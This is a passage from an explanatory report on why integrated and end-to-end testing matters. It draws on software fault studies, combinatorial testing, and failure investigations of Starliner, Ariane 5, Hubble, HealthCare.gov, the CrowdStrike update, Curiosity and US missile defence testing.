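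Perry and Stieg also asked programmers what would best have prevented each fault. For about one interface fault in nine, the programmers chose a formal specification of the interface, which is close to a written contract. For about one in four, they chose a walk-through, an informal discussion of how the application's processes affect each other. Perry and Stieg suspected that a general American bias against formal methods might explain part of this preference. Interface faults made up 80 per cent of the faults that programmers blamed on missing requirements, but 45 per cent of those they blamed on ambiguous requirements. This fits the theoretical concern that the dangerous gaps in a contract are unwritten conditions.

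### Faults that survived until the parts were joined

Testers at AT&T first tested isolated portions of the system, then the whole system in a laboratory. They found the most faults in requirements, design and coding alike during whole-system testing. Perry and Stieg found this unsurprising, because testers also looked hardest in that phase. The phases overlapped, and repairs kept introducing new faults, so some of the faults found in whole-system testing did not exist during the earlier tests.

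Problems with the test environment made up 19.1 per cent of all the reports, slightly more than coding faults. The laboratory had to imitate the system's surroundings, and had itself become a large and complex system that needed testing and updating. Some of the effort that a project spends on an integrated test therefore goes into repairing the test environment.

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study covers errors that testers found during integration and system testing of the software for two NASA planetary probes. According to The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), she classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. All 209 went undetected until engineers began joining the parts. As in White and Tilney's fifty end-to-end tests, some may have been ordinary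 mistakes that tests of a single part should have caught.

Two smaller studies found different common sources of error. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022), Nakajo's 1991 study of two system products and two firmware products traced major patterns of error to misunderstood hardware or software interfaces. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) examined errors that developers discovered only late, for example once the software was in use, and found that most were omitted logic, where the code was simpler than the problem required. A part may lack the logic for its own work or for an unusual reply from another part, so this class overlaps with interface faults. In both cases, an integrated test reveals the omission only if it includes the situation that needs the missing code.

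Most new distributed systems in manufacturing contain older, thoroughly tested components connected by new code. In *Testing for Imperfect Integration of Legacy Software Components*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Flater (2000) devised tests for faults in those connections and tried them on a prototype control system. He concluded that they added no significant value over traditional black-box testing, which checks a system's outputs without regard to its code. This result comes from one prototype and may not hold for other systems. It also doesn't support skipping the integrated test, because Flater assumed that integration and system testing would be done and studied whether special tests would improve it.

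### How many conditions a failure needs

A system with many settings has far too many combinations to test, as the chain of twenty small programs showed. That matters less if most failures depend on only a few settings at a time. *Software fault interactions and implications for software testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared failure records from several fields and found that combinations of relatively few conditions had caused the failures, where a condition is one input or setting having a particular value. Later work at NIST extended the finding, and NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that the failures in thousands of reports involved at most six interacting variables.

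A single condition is often enough to trigger a fault. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of operating-system functions in which trying each value at least once triggered more than 80 per cent of the detected errors. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, published in LogiGear Magazine by a company that sells testing services, cites earlier investigations in which testing every pair of values found 50 to 97 per cent of faults.

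Combinatorial testing uses this pattern by choosing a small set of tests that includes every combination of a few settings. Suppose a system has ten settings, A to J, each either on or off. They allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. There are 45 pairs of settings, and each pair has four possible states (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 180 states to cover. Six tests cover them all:

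| Test | Settings on | Settings off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F | G, H, I, J |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I | D, E, F, J |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J | B, C, F, I |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J | A, C, E, H |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J | A, B, D, G |

Each setting is on in exactly three of tests 2 to 6, and no two settings share the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five share at least one test, so every pair of settings is on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each setting is also on at least once while the other is off. Test 1 covers the case where both are off.

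These six tests would miss a failure that needs A, F and J all on, because no test has that combination. Twelve well-chosen tests cover every combination of states for any three settings, about 85 times fewer than the 1,024 needed to test every combination of all the settings. The reduction grows with the number of settings. Twenty on-off settings have over a million combinations, but eight tests can cover every pair of states. Testing every pair of input values would have exposed the division by zero in the earlier example.

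Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing* reports NIST's claim that combinatorial tests can match exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer runs. Kuhn and colleagues say this holds only if no fault needs more than the chosen number of conditions to trigger it and each variable has a small set of distinct values. Covering every pair of values for two settings with a hundred values each takes 10,000 tests. An AI agent that accepts any written instruction has no small set of values to combine.

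The method also covers only the settings testers thought to list. A table of switch positions would have left out the hours without power that mattered on the WIRE telescope. The maximum of six conditions comes from failures that somebody observed and explained. A failure that needed nine might be too rare to occur during the years the records cover, or too hard to diagnose.

Both conditions in one of Kuhn's pairs may affect the same part, in which case a component test could find the fault. The finding therefore can't be used to estimate how many faults need the parts to be joined. It does make a short integrated test more valuable, since a few dozen runs can cover the most likely combinations.

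### A base rate for release decisions

The studies of interface faults come nearer to such an estimate. Their shares differ mostly because they count different things:

| Faults counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that programmers corrected in two or more modules | 11 per cent | Basili and Perricone |
| Unexpected dependencies, unknown interactions and races | 17 per cent | Sum of four types in Perry and Stieg |
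| Interface errors | 39 per cent | Basili and Perricone |
| Interface faults | 49 per cent | Perry and Stieg |
| Interface faults | 68 per cent | Perry and Evangelist, cited by Perry and Stieg |

Classifying faults is partly a matter of judgement, and Basili and Perricone warn that another analyst might have read their five categories differently. When they reviewed the forms, the share of errors due to earlier bad repairs rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The AT&T programmers answered from memory, one to nine months after the repair. About a third of the questionnaires never came back, and managers did not let the researchers check the answers. AT&T tracked faults only from the testing phase onwards. Programmers had probably fixed many mistakes inside single parts before then, which would make the share of interface faults look larger.

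These projects were not a random sample. They came from organisations that kept good records and let researchers use them, and the programs date from the 1970s to the early 1990s. The pattern also varied between projects within the same organisation. In a more typical program from the laboratory that Basili and Perricone studied, most errors lay in the design of a single component. Basili and Perricone attributed the difference to the developers' experience with the application and to more stable requirements.

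All the counts include only faults that somebody found. Four per cent of the AT&T reports concerned faults left over from previous releases, some of which may have been impossible to find until people began using the system differently. Interaction faults that appear only under rare timing are the most likely to be missing from every record.

A decision-maker can still make a rough calculation. Suppose component tests have found 90 faults, which are all the faults such tests could find, and 11 to 17 per cent of the system's faults appear only when the parts are joined. Then about 11 to 18 faults remain. If one fault in twenty is serious, the chance that at least one of the remaining faults is serious is 43 to 60 per cent. This is the p in the earlier formula for deciding whether another test is worth its cost. The one in twenty is an invented figure, and each project should replace it with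 the share of serious faults in its own records. The calculation also counts errors that needed changes in several modules as interaction faults, though the two match only loosely.

It is reasonable to assume that a large new system still has interaction faults after its component tests, and the chance that one of them is serious is too high to ignore. The estimate should be lower for a small change to a familiar system, but too few records have been published to show how much lower. The organisation's own fault history is a better guide. If its engineers recorded whether a test of one part could have caught each fault, they would have a base rate for their own kind of system after a few releases.

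## Accident investigations of spacecraft and software services

Defect records show how many faults occur at the interfaces between components, but they rarely include why a project skipped the test that would have found a fault, or what the fault later did in service. Accident investigators look into both. They can interview the engineers, read old test plans and sometimes recover the hardware and run the missing test.

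### Starliner

Boeing developed the Starliner capsule under a $4.2 billion NASA contract to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On 20 December 2019 it made its first flight into space, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket built by United Launch Alliance (ULA). The capsule had to fire its own engines about half an hour after liftoff to reach a stable orbit, and its software timed this burn by a mission clock.

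Starliner set its clock by reading the time from the rocket's computer. NASA explained that the rocket sets the correct time only in the last phase of the countdown, and Starliner read the value before that phase began. The clock was therefore about eleven hours ahead, so the software treated the burn as long past and skipped it. Controllers tried to order the burn from Houston, but the radio link kept failing. By the time they got through, the capsule had used too much fuel on its steering thrusters to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days later.

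Boeing tested the flight software in pieces, one phase of the mission at a time. Aerospace America reported that, for the launch, Boeing sent boxes of Starliner's electronics, loaded with the flight software, to ULA's laboratory in Denver to test them with the rocket's systems. The joint simulation ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, conceded in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that a run only minutes longer would have exposed the error.

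Dividing a mission into segments is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning applied to stretches of time instead of parts. Each segment's test starts from an assumed state, and someone has to check that the previous segment will produce that state. The launch test ended with the clock wrong, but nothing before separation depended on the clock. Testers of the later segments presumably set the clock correctly before they began, much as the testers of STEP Mission 1 reset theirs to zero before every orbit.

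After the missed burn, Boeing's engineers searched the rest of the code while the capsule was still in orbit and found a more dangerous error. Just before re-entry, Starliner's service module separates from the crew module and fires its thrusters to move clear. The software uses a "jet map" to match its commands to the right thrusters and valves, and it needs a different map after separation. The service module's propulsion controller was an older design from another programme, and SpaceNews reported that its interface documents included only the map for the joined spacecraft. With the wrong map, the service module could have struck the crew module and damaged its heat shield. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* quotes Paul Hill, of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, on "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure".

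Boeing had tested this sequence as well, but with an emulator, because the real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the service module's thrusters. The emulator also lacked the right map, so the test passed. By December the controller was back in the laboratory. During the flight, engineers reran the sequence with it, saw the fault, and sent up corrected software about three hours before landing.

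Of Starliner's two software errors, only the clock error supports the common use of Starliner as a case for end-to-end testing. A longer test would have caught it without better hardware. The map error appeared in a test of one short segment once the real controller was present, and a simulation of the whole mission would have missed it if it had used the same emulator.

The radio problem would probably have escaped both kinds of test. The capsule had trouble locking on to its relay satellites 37 times in two days, 36 of them over northern Europe and Russia, and NASA traced the trouble to radio interference. A laboratory could have reproduced the interference only if somebody had already known about it. One purpose of the flight, which NASA required before it would put astronauts on board, was to find such problems. Flying without a crew limited the harm that an untested combination could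 do.

### Boeing's defence and the change of practice

In late February 2020, HeraldNet reported that members of the safety panel had learned only that month that Boeing had not run a full end-to-end laboratory test of Starliner with the Atlas V. Mulholland responded a few days later. According to Weitering's *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (2020), he said that Boeing had done extensive joint testing in Denver and Houston and had judged its tests of separate segments "adequate and comprehensive". A single run from launch to docking would have occupied the computers for more than 25 hours. He denied that the team had knowingly taken shortcuts and said that the approach was not unique to Boeing. He also said the team had not recognised how much depended on the mission clock.

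The length of the run explains why Boeing did not simulate everything from launch to docking, but not why the joint test stopped at separation, minutes before the burn was due. Short tests do have an advantage, because engineers can repeat them under many different conditions in the time one day-long run would take. But the remark about the clock is also a reason for a long run. Testers who choose segments must decide in advance which links between them matter, whereas a continuous run also includes links nobody has thought about.

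The later code audit gives some support to Boeing's testing by segments, which had apparently caught most of the errors. Early in February, NASA's spaceflight chief, Douglas Loverro, did not know whether the software contained two errors or "many hundred". He also called NASA's own oversight insufficient. By the end of the month, reviewers had finished the parts of the million-line program with the most complex logic and most of the simpler parts. They had found a few gaps in testing but no further errors, according to SpaceNews.

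NASA classed Starliner's Orbital Flight Test as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004. A joint NASA and Boeing review team first listed 61 corrective actions. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reported a final count of 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. One called for an end-to-end test before every Starliner flight, which BGR added should use as much flight hardware as is available. Boeing committed to simulating each mission from launch to docking and from undocking to landing, and to specifying which real components must be in the laboratory for each test. NASA also planned to review the interface documents to identify where the definitive data for each connection were, which addresses the missing jet map more directly than a longer test would.

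In October 2020 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recommended that NASA set up the resources for integrated end-to-end testing of all the flight computers in its Artemis Moon programme, according to NASASpaceflight's *ASAP urges NASA to build cross-program computer test capability for Artemis* (2020).

In August 2021, an attempt to repeat Starliner's uncrewed flight ended on the ground because valves in the propulsion system stuck. The repeat flight reached the station in May 2022. On the first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, several thrusters failed during the approach, and NASA later brought the capsule home empty. Even long simulated missions in a software laboratory would probably not reveal corroded valves or overheated thrusters.

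### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that it carried four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board established in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the cause was a number too large for the space a program had reserved for it.

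Ariane 5's guidance unit, which measures the rocket's angles and velocities, came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One of its routines aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff. The extra running time had been useful in an Ariane 4 countdown but served no purpose on Ariane 5. Ariane 5 also built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the routine failed when converting a related value to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. An identical backup unit, running the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

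The supplier had tested the guidance unit against heat, vibration and similar stresses, beyond what Ariane 5 required. But the supplier had never run it through an Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The engineers responsible for the whole control system ran many simulated flights with real equipment, but they replaced the guidance units with software models.

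Their original plan had included the real units. In 1992 the project dropped them for four reasons:

- The units already counted as fully qualified by their own tests.
- The test signals could not match the precision of the real sensors.
- Only a model could simulate a unit's failures.
- The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the arguments for simulating a critical unit as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that the unit was fit for the new rocket because it had passed its own tests or flown on Ariane 4. Each group of testers had relied on tests that the other had not run. The board's rule was that a simulator may replace a real part only after a careful check that earlier tests of that part left nothing out. This rule is useful beyond rocketry because engineers can check on paper whether a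 part meets it before deciding to use a simulator.

The board had strong grounds for saying that the missing test would have revealed the failure. After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software on a computer with the actual trajectory, and the same chain of events followed. The supplier could have done the test without the rest of the rocket by mounting one unit on a turntable, feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory, and watching it shut down. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* nevertheless includes complete simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as technically feasible.

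### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in April 1990, and by June its managers knew that it could not focus properly. Its 2.4-metre main mirror was too flat towards the edge, by ten times the permitted error. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) describes the cause. Technicians at the Perkin-Elmer Corporation had shaped the mirror by repeatedly polishing it and measuring it with reflected light. The measuring device, made of two small mirrors and a lens, served as an optical template. Its spacings had to be right to a hundredth of a millimetre, but the lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. As a result, the technicians polished the mirror to match a faulty template almost perfectly.

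Nobody tested the image quality of the assembled Hubble telescope on the ground. A test as accurate as the telescope itself would have needed up to two more mirrors at least as large as Hubble's main mirror, and would have cost about as much as the optical assembly. Engineers believed that anything less accurate would be meaningless, since both of Hubble's mirrors had beaten their specifications when tested separately. The investigation board noted that a much cruder test would have revealed an error as large as the one in the main mirror. The builders checked the telescope's focus by shining light through a small part of the opening, but they did not use the result to check the mirror's shape.

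The most damaging evidence came from Perkin-Elmer's own earlier component tests. The company had a second device for checking its template and a third, made only of lenses, for an unrelated measurement. Both showed the error. Staff dismissed the results because they considered those instruments less accurate than the template. The board found that both were easily good enough to detect the error, since even the less accurate one was accurate to about a third of the error it had shown.

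Some members of the division that made the mirror were worried, but their concerns did not reach the company's own optical designers or NASA. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple tests for a gross error. Managers, facing rising costs and the threat of cancellation, did not seriously consider the tests. The Eastman Kodak Company had also made a spare mirror using entirely different methods, but nobody used that mirror or Kodak's instruments as a cross-check.

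Hubble is a weak example of an interaction fault because the fault lay in one part. Testing the whole telescope would have helped by providing a second, independent check of that part. Astronauts fitted corrective optics in December 1993. Few spacecraft can be repaired that way, and this repair was possible only because Hubble's designers had planned for visits.

### HealthCare.gov

On 1 October 2013 the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in 36 states could buy health insurance. Outages and malfunctions began immediately. The site connected several new systems, including one that confirmed users' identities, one that handled applications, and a hub that checked applicants' details against other agencies' records. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had assigned these systems to several contractors.

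Investigators from the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog for the health department that includes CMS, interviewed 86 people and found that CMS never completed an end-to-end test because the components arrived too late. One contractor said, "You can't test what is not built". The staff knew by August that they would not finish testing. One technical official described the launch itself as a test, after which CMS would fix what went wrong, as it had with earlier programmes.

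CMS could have delayed the launch to make time for the test. An earlier Medicare website had launched three weeks late, and the law required only that insurance cover begin by 1 January 2014. Some staff and contractors thought the law required the site to open on 1 October, and others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress who wanted to repeal the programme.

A small test shortly before the launch shows what more testing could have done. On 26 September, officials found that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. A contractor rented planes to bring in equipment and more than doubled the computing capacity in three days, but it was still inadequate after the launch.

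It is less certain that a full end-to-end test would have prevented HealthCare.gov's breakdown. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that CMS and its contractors had identified coding errors before the launch but had not adequately corrected them. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2015) also reported that 58 of 83 test cases sampled from the main application system did not record whether the system had passed, so even the component evidence was poor. The inspector general considered the absence of clear leadership the most critical failing and described managers who had grown used to bad news and never seriously discussed delay. The formula for deciding whether to run another test assumes that somebody will repair the faults the test finds. Further testing is worth much less when the launch date is fixed regardless of the results.

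CMS recovered the site within two months, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through it by the end of the first enrolment period. Still, opening it everywhere on the same day made the failure larger than necessary.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the computers that had already installed it crashed again whenever they restarted, and many needed repair by hand.

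CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, described a mismatch between the sensor, a program that runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of attack, and a small file of detection rules. The company sends out such files far more often than new versions of the sensor. A new type of rule could examine 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so the sensor never had to look it up. A rule in the July file required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

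The company had tested the new type of rule in March, but again with a rule that accepted any twenty-first value. Several rule files released in April had caused no trouble. For each new file, CrowdStrike relied on a separate program, the Content Validator, which checked the file without running it in the sensor. The validator's checks were based on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. Like Boeing's emulator, it contained the same mistake as the part it was meant to check.

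CrowdStrike could easily have loaded the file into a real sensor on one ordinary Windows machine, which would almost certainly have crashed within moments. A single condition triggered the crash, and tests that try every type of value at least once are designed to find such conditions. The company had treated the sensor as software that needed a full release test and the rule file as data that didn't, although the two together formed the deployed configuration. It undertook to test new rule files in the component that reads them and to release them in stages, a remedy that developers of AI systems also use.

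### Hindsight and selection

Investigators studied all these systems because they failed. They wrote detailed reports on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but nobody investigates an aircraft that has the same gaps in its testing and flies safely. Every project also omits some tests, so after a failure investigators can nearly always name one that would have helped.

Suppose ten projects fail because of a fault that a certain test would have found. If twenty projects skipped the test, half of them failed, and skipping it was reckless. If ten thousand skipped it, one in a thousand failed, and the test may not have been worth running. The ten accident reports could be identical in both cases. Mulholland remarked that other programmes also tested in segments, but nobody can say how dangerous the practice is without knowing how many of them flew successfully.

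Hindsight also distorts how people interpret single cases. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, and tended to think they would have predicted it. The Hubble board acknowledged that its judgements benefited from hindsight, and that it could hardly be fair to people who had worked amid crises over cost and schedule.

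One guard against this is to check whether anyone wanted the test before the failure, as someone did in three of the cases. The Ariane project had planned to include the real guidance units in testing, an advisory group had suggested simple checks of Hubble's mirror, and contractors on HealthCare.gov knew what they were leaving out. The Starliner safety panel, by contrast, learned of the missing run after the flight. Prior warnings make it less likely that investigators invented the need for a test afterward, although projects that succeeded must have ignored plenty of warnings too.

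Investigators tend to recommend fuller end-to-end tests. In most of these cases, something much smaller would have found the fault:

| Failure | Smallest test likely to have exposed it | What the test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starliner's clock | Joint launch simulation continued past the first burn | Capsule computers and simulated rocket |
| Starliner's thruster map | The separation sequence run with the real controller | Flight software and controller |
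| Ariane 501 | Guidance unit fed the new rocket's trajectory | One part |
| Hubble | A rough independent check of the mirror | One part |
| HealthCare.gov | Trial of the assembled site with realistic numbers of users | Nearly the whole system |
| CrowdStrike | New rule file loaded into a real sensor | Two parts on one computer |

This evidence supports whole-system testing less strongly than the recommendations suggest. In four of the six rows, the hidden fault was an assumption shared by the part under test and a stand-in, specification or measuring device. But the table relies on hindsight, since nobody knew before these failures which small test to run.

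### Curiosity

For comparison, NASA's Curiosity rover, which weighs about 900 kilograms, landed successfully on Mars in August 2012 although its engineers had never run the landing sequence from start to finish. The spacecraft entered the atmosphere at nearly six kilometres a second, slowed behind a heat shield, and opened a parachute while still travelling faster than sound. It then dropped the parachute and descended on rocket engines. Near the ground, the part carrying the engines lowered the rover on cords about seven and a half metres long, set it on its wheels, cut the cords and flew away. The landing took about seven minutes, and radio signals took almost fourteen to reach Earth, so nobody there could intervene.

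Gravity on Mars is 38 per cent as strong as on Earth, and the air is about a hundredth as dense. No site on Earth combines these conditions with the entry speed, so a full test was infeasible in White and Tilney's terms, unlike the tests omitted for Starliner and CrowdStrike.

The engineers tested the parts under conditions as close to those on Mars as they could create, and sometimes harsher. They heated samples of the heat shield in jets of hot gas and replaced the first material when it failed. They opened full-size parachutes in a very large wind tunnel, fired the engines on stands, and lowered a test rover from a rig. They also flew the landing radar over the California desert on a helicopter and a fighter jet. Each test covered one phase of the landing, as Boeing's segments did.

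Engineers used simulation to connect the stretches of the landing. They ran thousands of complete landings on computers, randomly varying the winds, air density, navigation errors and engine performance. Unlike Boeing's runs, these covered the whole sequence from end to end, but they used models in place of nearly everything physical. The component tests mattered partly because their measurements showed whether those models, such as the one of the parachute, were accurate.

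The design also reduced what the engineers had to prove. The heat shield's shape, the type of parachute and the engines all drew on the Viking landers of 1976. The rover's computer detected touchdown from the drop in engine thrust once the wheels carried the rover's weight, so it needed no touch sensor that might give a false signal. Curiosity landed about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of its target zone, which suggests that the models had been good.

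A single successful landing is little evidence that the method is reliable, because at 95 per cent confidence it rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Perseverance landed in 2021 with nearly the same system as Curiosity, and two successes rule out only rates above about 78 per cent. Engineers also could not rehearse the full landing of Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in its legs gave a false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software shut off the engines too early. A ground test of the legs had not shown this because technicians had wired the sensors wrongly. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

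Later parachute tests showed that NASA had weaker grounds for trusting Curiosity's parachute than the successful landing suggested. Engineers had tested the parachute's strength at low speed and relied on the Viking programme's high-altitude tests for its behaviour above the speed of sound. In 2014 and 2015 NASA opened larger parachutes at supersonic speed high above Hawaii, and both tore, although NASA had loaded parachutes of that size heavily in slower tests. NASA therefore launched Perseverance's parachute design on small rockets before the mission and opened it at supersonic speed three times. Nobody could rehearse the whole landing on Earth, but engineers had been able to test parachutes at supersonic speed since the 1970s.

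## Missile defence: fielding first and testing the whole later

The Curiosity team could at least measure the conditions its rover would meet, because Mars does not react to what engineers send there. Designers of a defence against nuclear missiles face an attacker who chooses the conditions and has good reason to make them unlike the tests. In 1985 American computer scientists argued publicly about whether anyone could trust such a system before a war. The United States later put a much smaller system into service and has spent two decades testing it since.

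### The software dispute of 1985

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research effort that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It aimed to find out whether weapons in space and on the ground could stop a Soviet attack with thousands of warheads. Software would have to detect the launches, track every object, separate warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each target.

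David Parnas, a software engineer and long-time adviser to the US Naval Research Laboratory, joined the Pentagon's panel on this software in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The attacker decides what the system will meet. Its designers cannot know how the warheads and decoys will behave, or which satellites, weapons and radio links will still be working.
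2. Nobody can therefore test the system under realistic conditions before the war.
3. The battle will last between 30 and 90 minutes, which is too short for programmers to find and correct a fault.
4. Large programs become trustworthy only after realistic testing and use have exposed their faults.
5. No known method of writing or proving software removes that need. A proof compares a program with a specification, and nobody can write a correct specification for an unknown attack.

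Parnas supported the claim about large programs by comparing software with other engineering products. A beam that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will hold fifteen, because steel responds smoothly to load, but a program that handles ten targets and twenty targets may fail at fifteen, so tests are weak evidence about the cases between them. He claimed that nobody could have good reason to believe the software would work, not that it was certain to fail. As a result, he argued, the United States would never dare to give up its own missiles and the Soviet Union would build more.

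The rest of the panel, which took the name Eastport Study Group, replied in December 1985. Its members thought the software was feasible, but only if designers chose the architecture with software in mind. They criticised the companies behind the first designs for choosing the sensors and weapons first and expecting programmers to fit the software around them. They wanted groups of weapons that would act mostly on their own and exchange little information, rather than tight central control. Two groups might then fire at the same missile, but the panel considered that waste acceptable in exchange for simpler software. Testers could test a few groups and infer how the full system would perform.

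This argument calls for designing the system so that its performance can be inferred from that of its parts. Parnas attacked this kind of argument at its weakest point in a later essay. He wrote that inferring the whole system's performance from that of one battle station assumes that stations affect each other only through the messages they send. But they also share targets and surroundings. One station's hit could create debris that blinds its neighbour's sensors, and the loss of one station could overload the rest. He also doubted that a station could tell warheads from decoys without data from others, or that its own software would be small.

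The telephone network, which some SDI supporters had cited as proof that large distributed software could be reliable, later illustrated his worry. In January 1990 an AT&T switch recovered from a minor fault and sent routine messages to neighbouring switches. An error in recently installed software made those switches reset in turn, and about half of the company's long-distance calls failed for nine hours. AT&T's engineers could at least study the failure as it happened and restore service the same day, which premise 3 rules out for a missile battle.

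Both sides accepted that no one would ever rehearse a full attack. They disagreed about whether designers could limit interactions between the groups strictly enough for a small test to count as evidence about the whole system. The government never built the system, so experience never settled the dispute. After the Soviet Union collapsed, later administrations took on the smaller task of stopping a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. A weaker enemy can do less to disrupt the sensors and communications, which makes the first premise easier to satisfy, but it can still use decoys.

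### Fielding the system in 2004

The system that followed is called Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), because it attacks warheads while they coast through space. A defence by GMD is a chain in which each step depends on the previous one:

- Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars on land and at sea track the missile and whatever it releases.
- Computers at control centres in Alaska and Colorado combine the tracks and calculate where an interceptor could meet the warhead. Soldiers decide whether to fire.
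- A three-stage rocket leaves its silo in Alaska or California and carries a kill vehicle, a small spacecraft with its own sensors and thrusters, above the atmosphere.
- The kill vehicle picks out the warhead from the objects around it and destroys it by collision, with no explosive.

In 1999 Congress committed the United States to deploying a national missile defence as soon as technologically possible, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) reports that the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, advised in August 2000 that the test results justified further development but not deployment. Two of the first three intercept attempts had failed. President Clinton left the decision to his successor, and in December 2002 President Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding the system by 2004. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, promised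 only a "very preliminary, modest capability".

GAO found that no component due for service in September 2004 had flown in its deployed configuration. The intercept tests had relied on stand-ins at almost every link of the chain:

| In service | In the intercept tests before 2004 |
|---|---|
| Three-stage rocket | A shorter-range substitute |
| Early-warning radar in California tracks the warhead | A transmitter on the target answers a test-range radar in Hawaii |
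| Cobra Dane radar in Alaska, essential against North Korea | Took no part |
| Silos in Alaska and California | A launch site on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific |
| Attack without warning | Rehearsed, with the target's properties known in advance |

The target carried a transmitter because no operational radar could track targets accurately enough over that stretch of the Pacific, but this meant that the target helped the defence to find it. DOT&E had wanted trials with decoys that a small country could make, including some that young engineers had built for the Pentagon from open literature and shop-bought parts. GAO found no intercept test with such decoys in the plan through 2007. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which runs the programme, had also cut the number of flight tests planned up to 2005 from 19 to 12.

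The Missile Defense Agency planned no operational test before fielding. In April 2004 GAO asked for independent, realistic tests of each version being fielded. The Pentagon answered that the law required formal operational testing only before full-rate production, a stage it had not declared. The Pentagon put six interceptors into silos in Alaska between July and November.

According to DOT&E's *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)* that year, there was too little end-to-end data to describe the system's capabilities with confidence, but some limited capability probably existed. Both judgements were reasonable. Engineers had shown that a kill vehicle could hit a warhead in space, and ground exercises had shown that the control centres could exchange data, but nobody had shown that the whole sequence would work, from the first radar contact to the collision. In the next two attempts, in December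 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left its silo, because of a software fault in the first and a stuck support arm in the second. Both faults occurred in the launch, one of the simpler steps.

### The intercept record

In September 2006 a production interceptor launched from an operational silo in California, guided by the early-warning radar there, hit a target launched from Alaska. Soldiers ran every control position except the radar, which two contractors and a military expert supervised. DOT&E's 2006 edition of *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)* classes the flight as a successful end-to-end test of a single thread, meaning one radar, one interceptor and one simple target. The flight did not test merging tracks from several radars, which a real engagement would probably require.

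Even the success of the intercept is disputed. Hitting the target was not a formal objective of the test, and the interceptor struck only a glancing blow. The Pentagon counts it as a success, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* quotes Michael Gilmore, a later director of DOT&E, who scored it "a hit, but not a kill".

GMD's record is worse than the Missile Defense Agency's overall total suggests. By 2021 the agency counted 92 hits in 112 attempts, or 82 per cent, but that figure combines GMD with three systems that mostly face shorter-range missiles. For GMD alone, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) lists ten attempts up to February 2005, half of which failed. The Pentagon counted nine hits in seventeen attempts by the time the Union of Concerned Scientists disputed the 2006 result. Official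 reports then add three hits, in the Missile Defense Agency's *Homeland Missile Defense System Successfully Intercepts ICBM Target* (2017) and in DOT&E's accounts of 2019 and 2023.

| Period | Attempts | Hits, by the Pentagon's count | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to February 2005 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2006 to 2014 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2017 to 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 |

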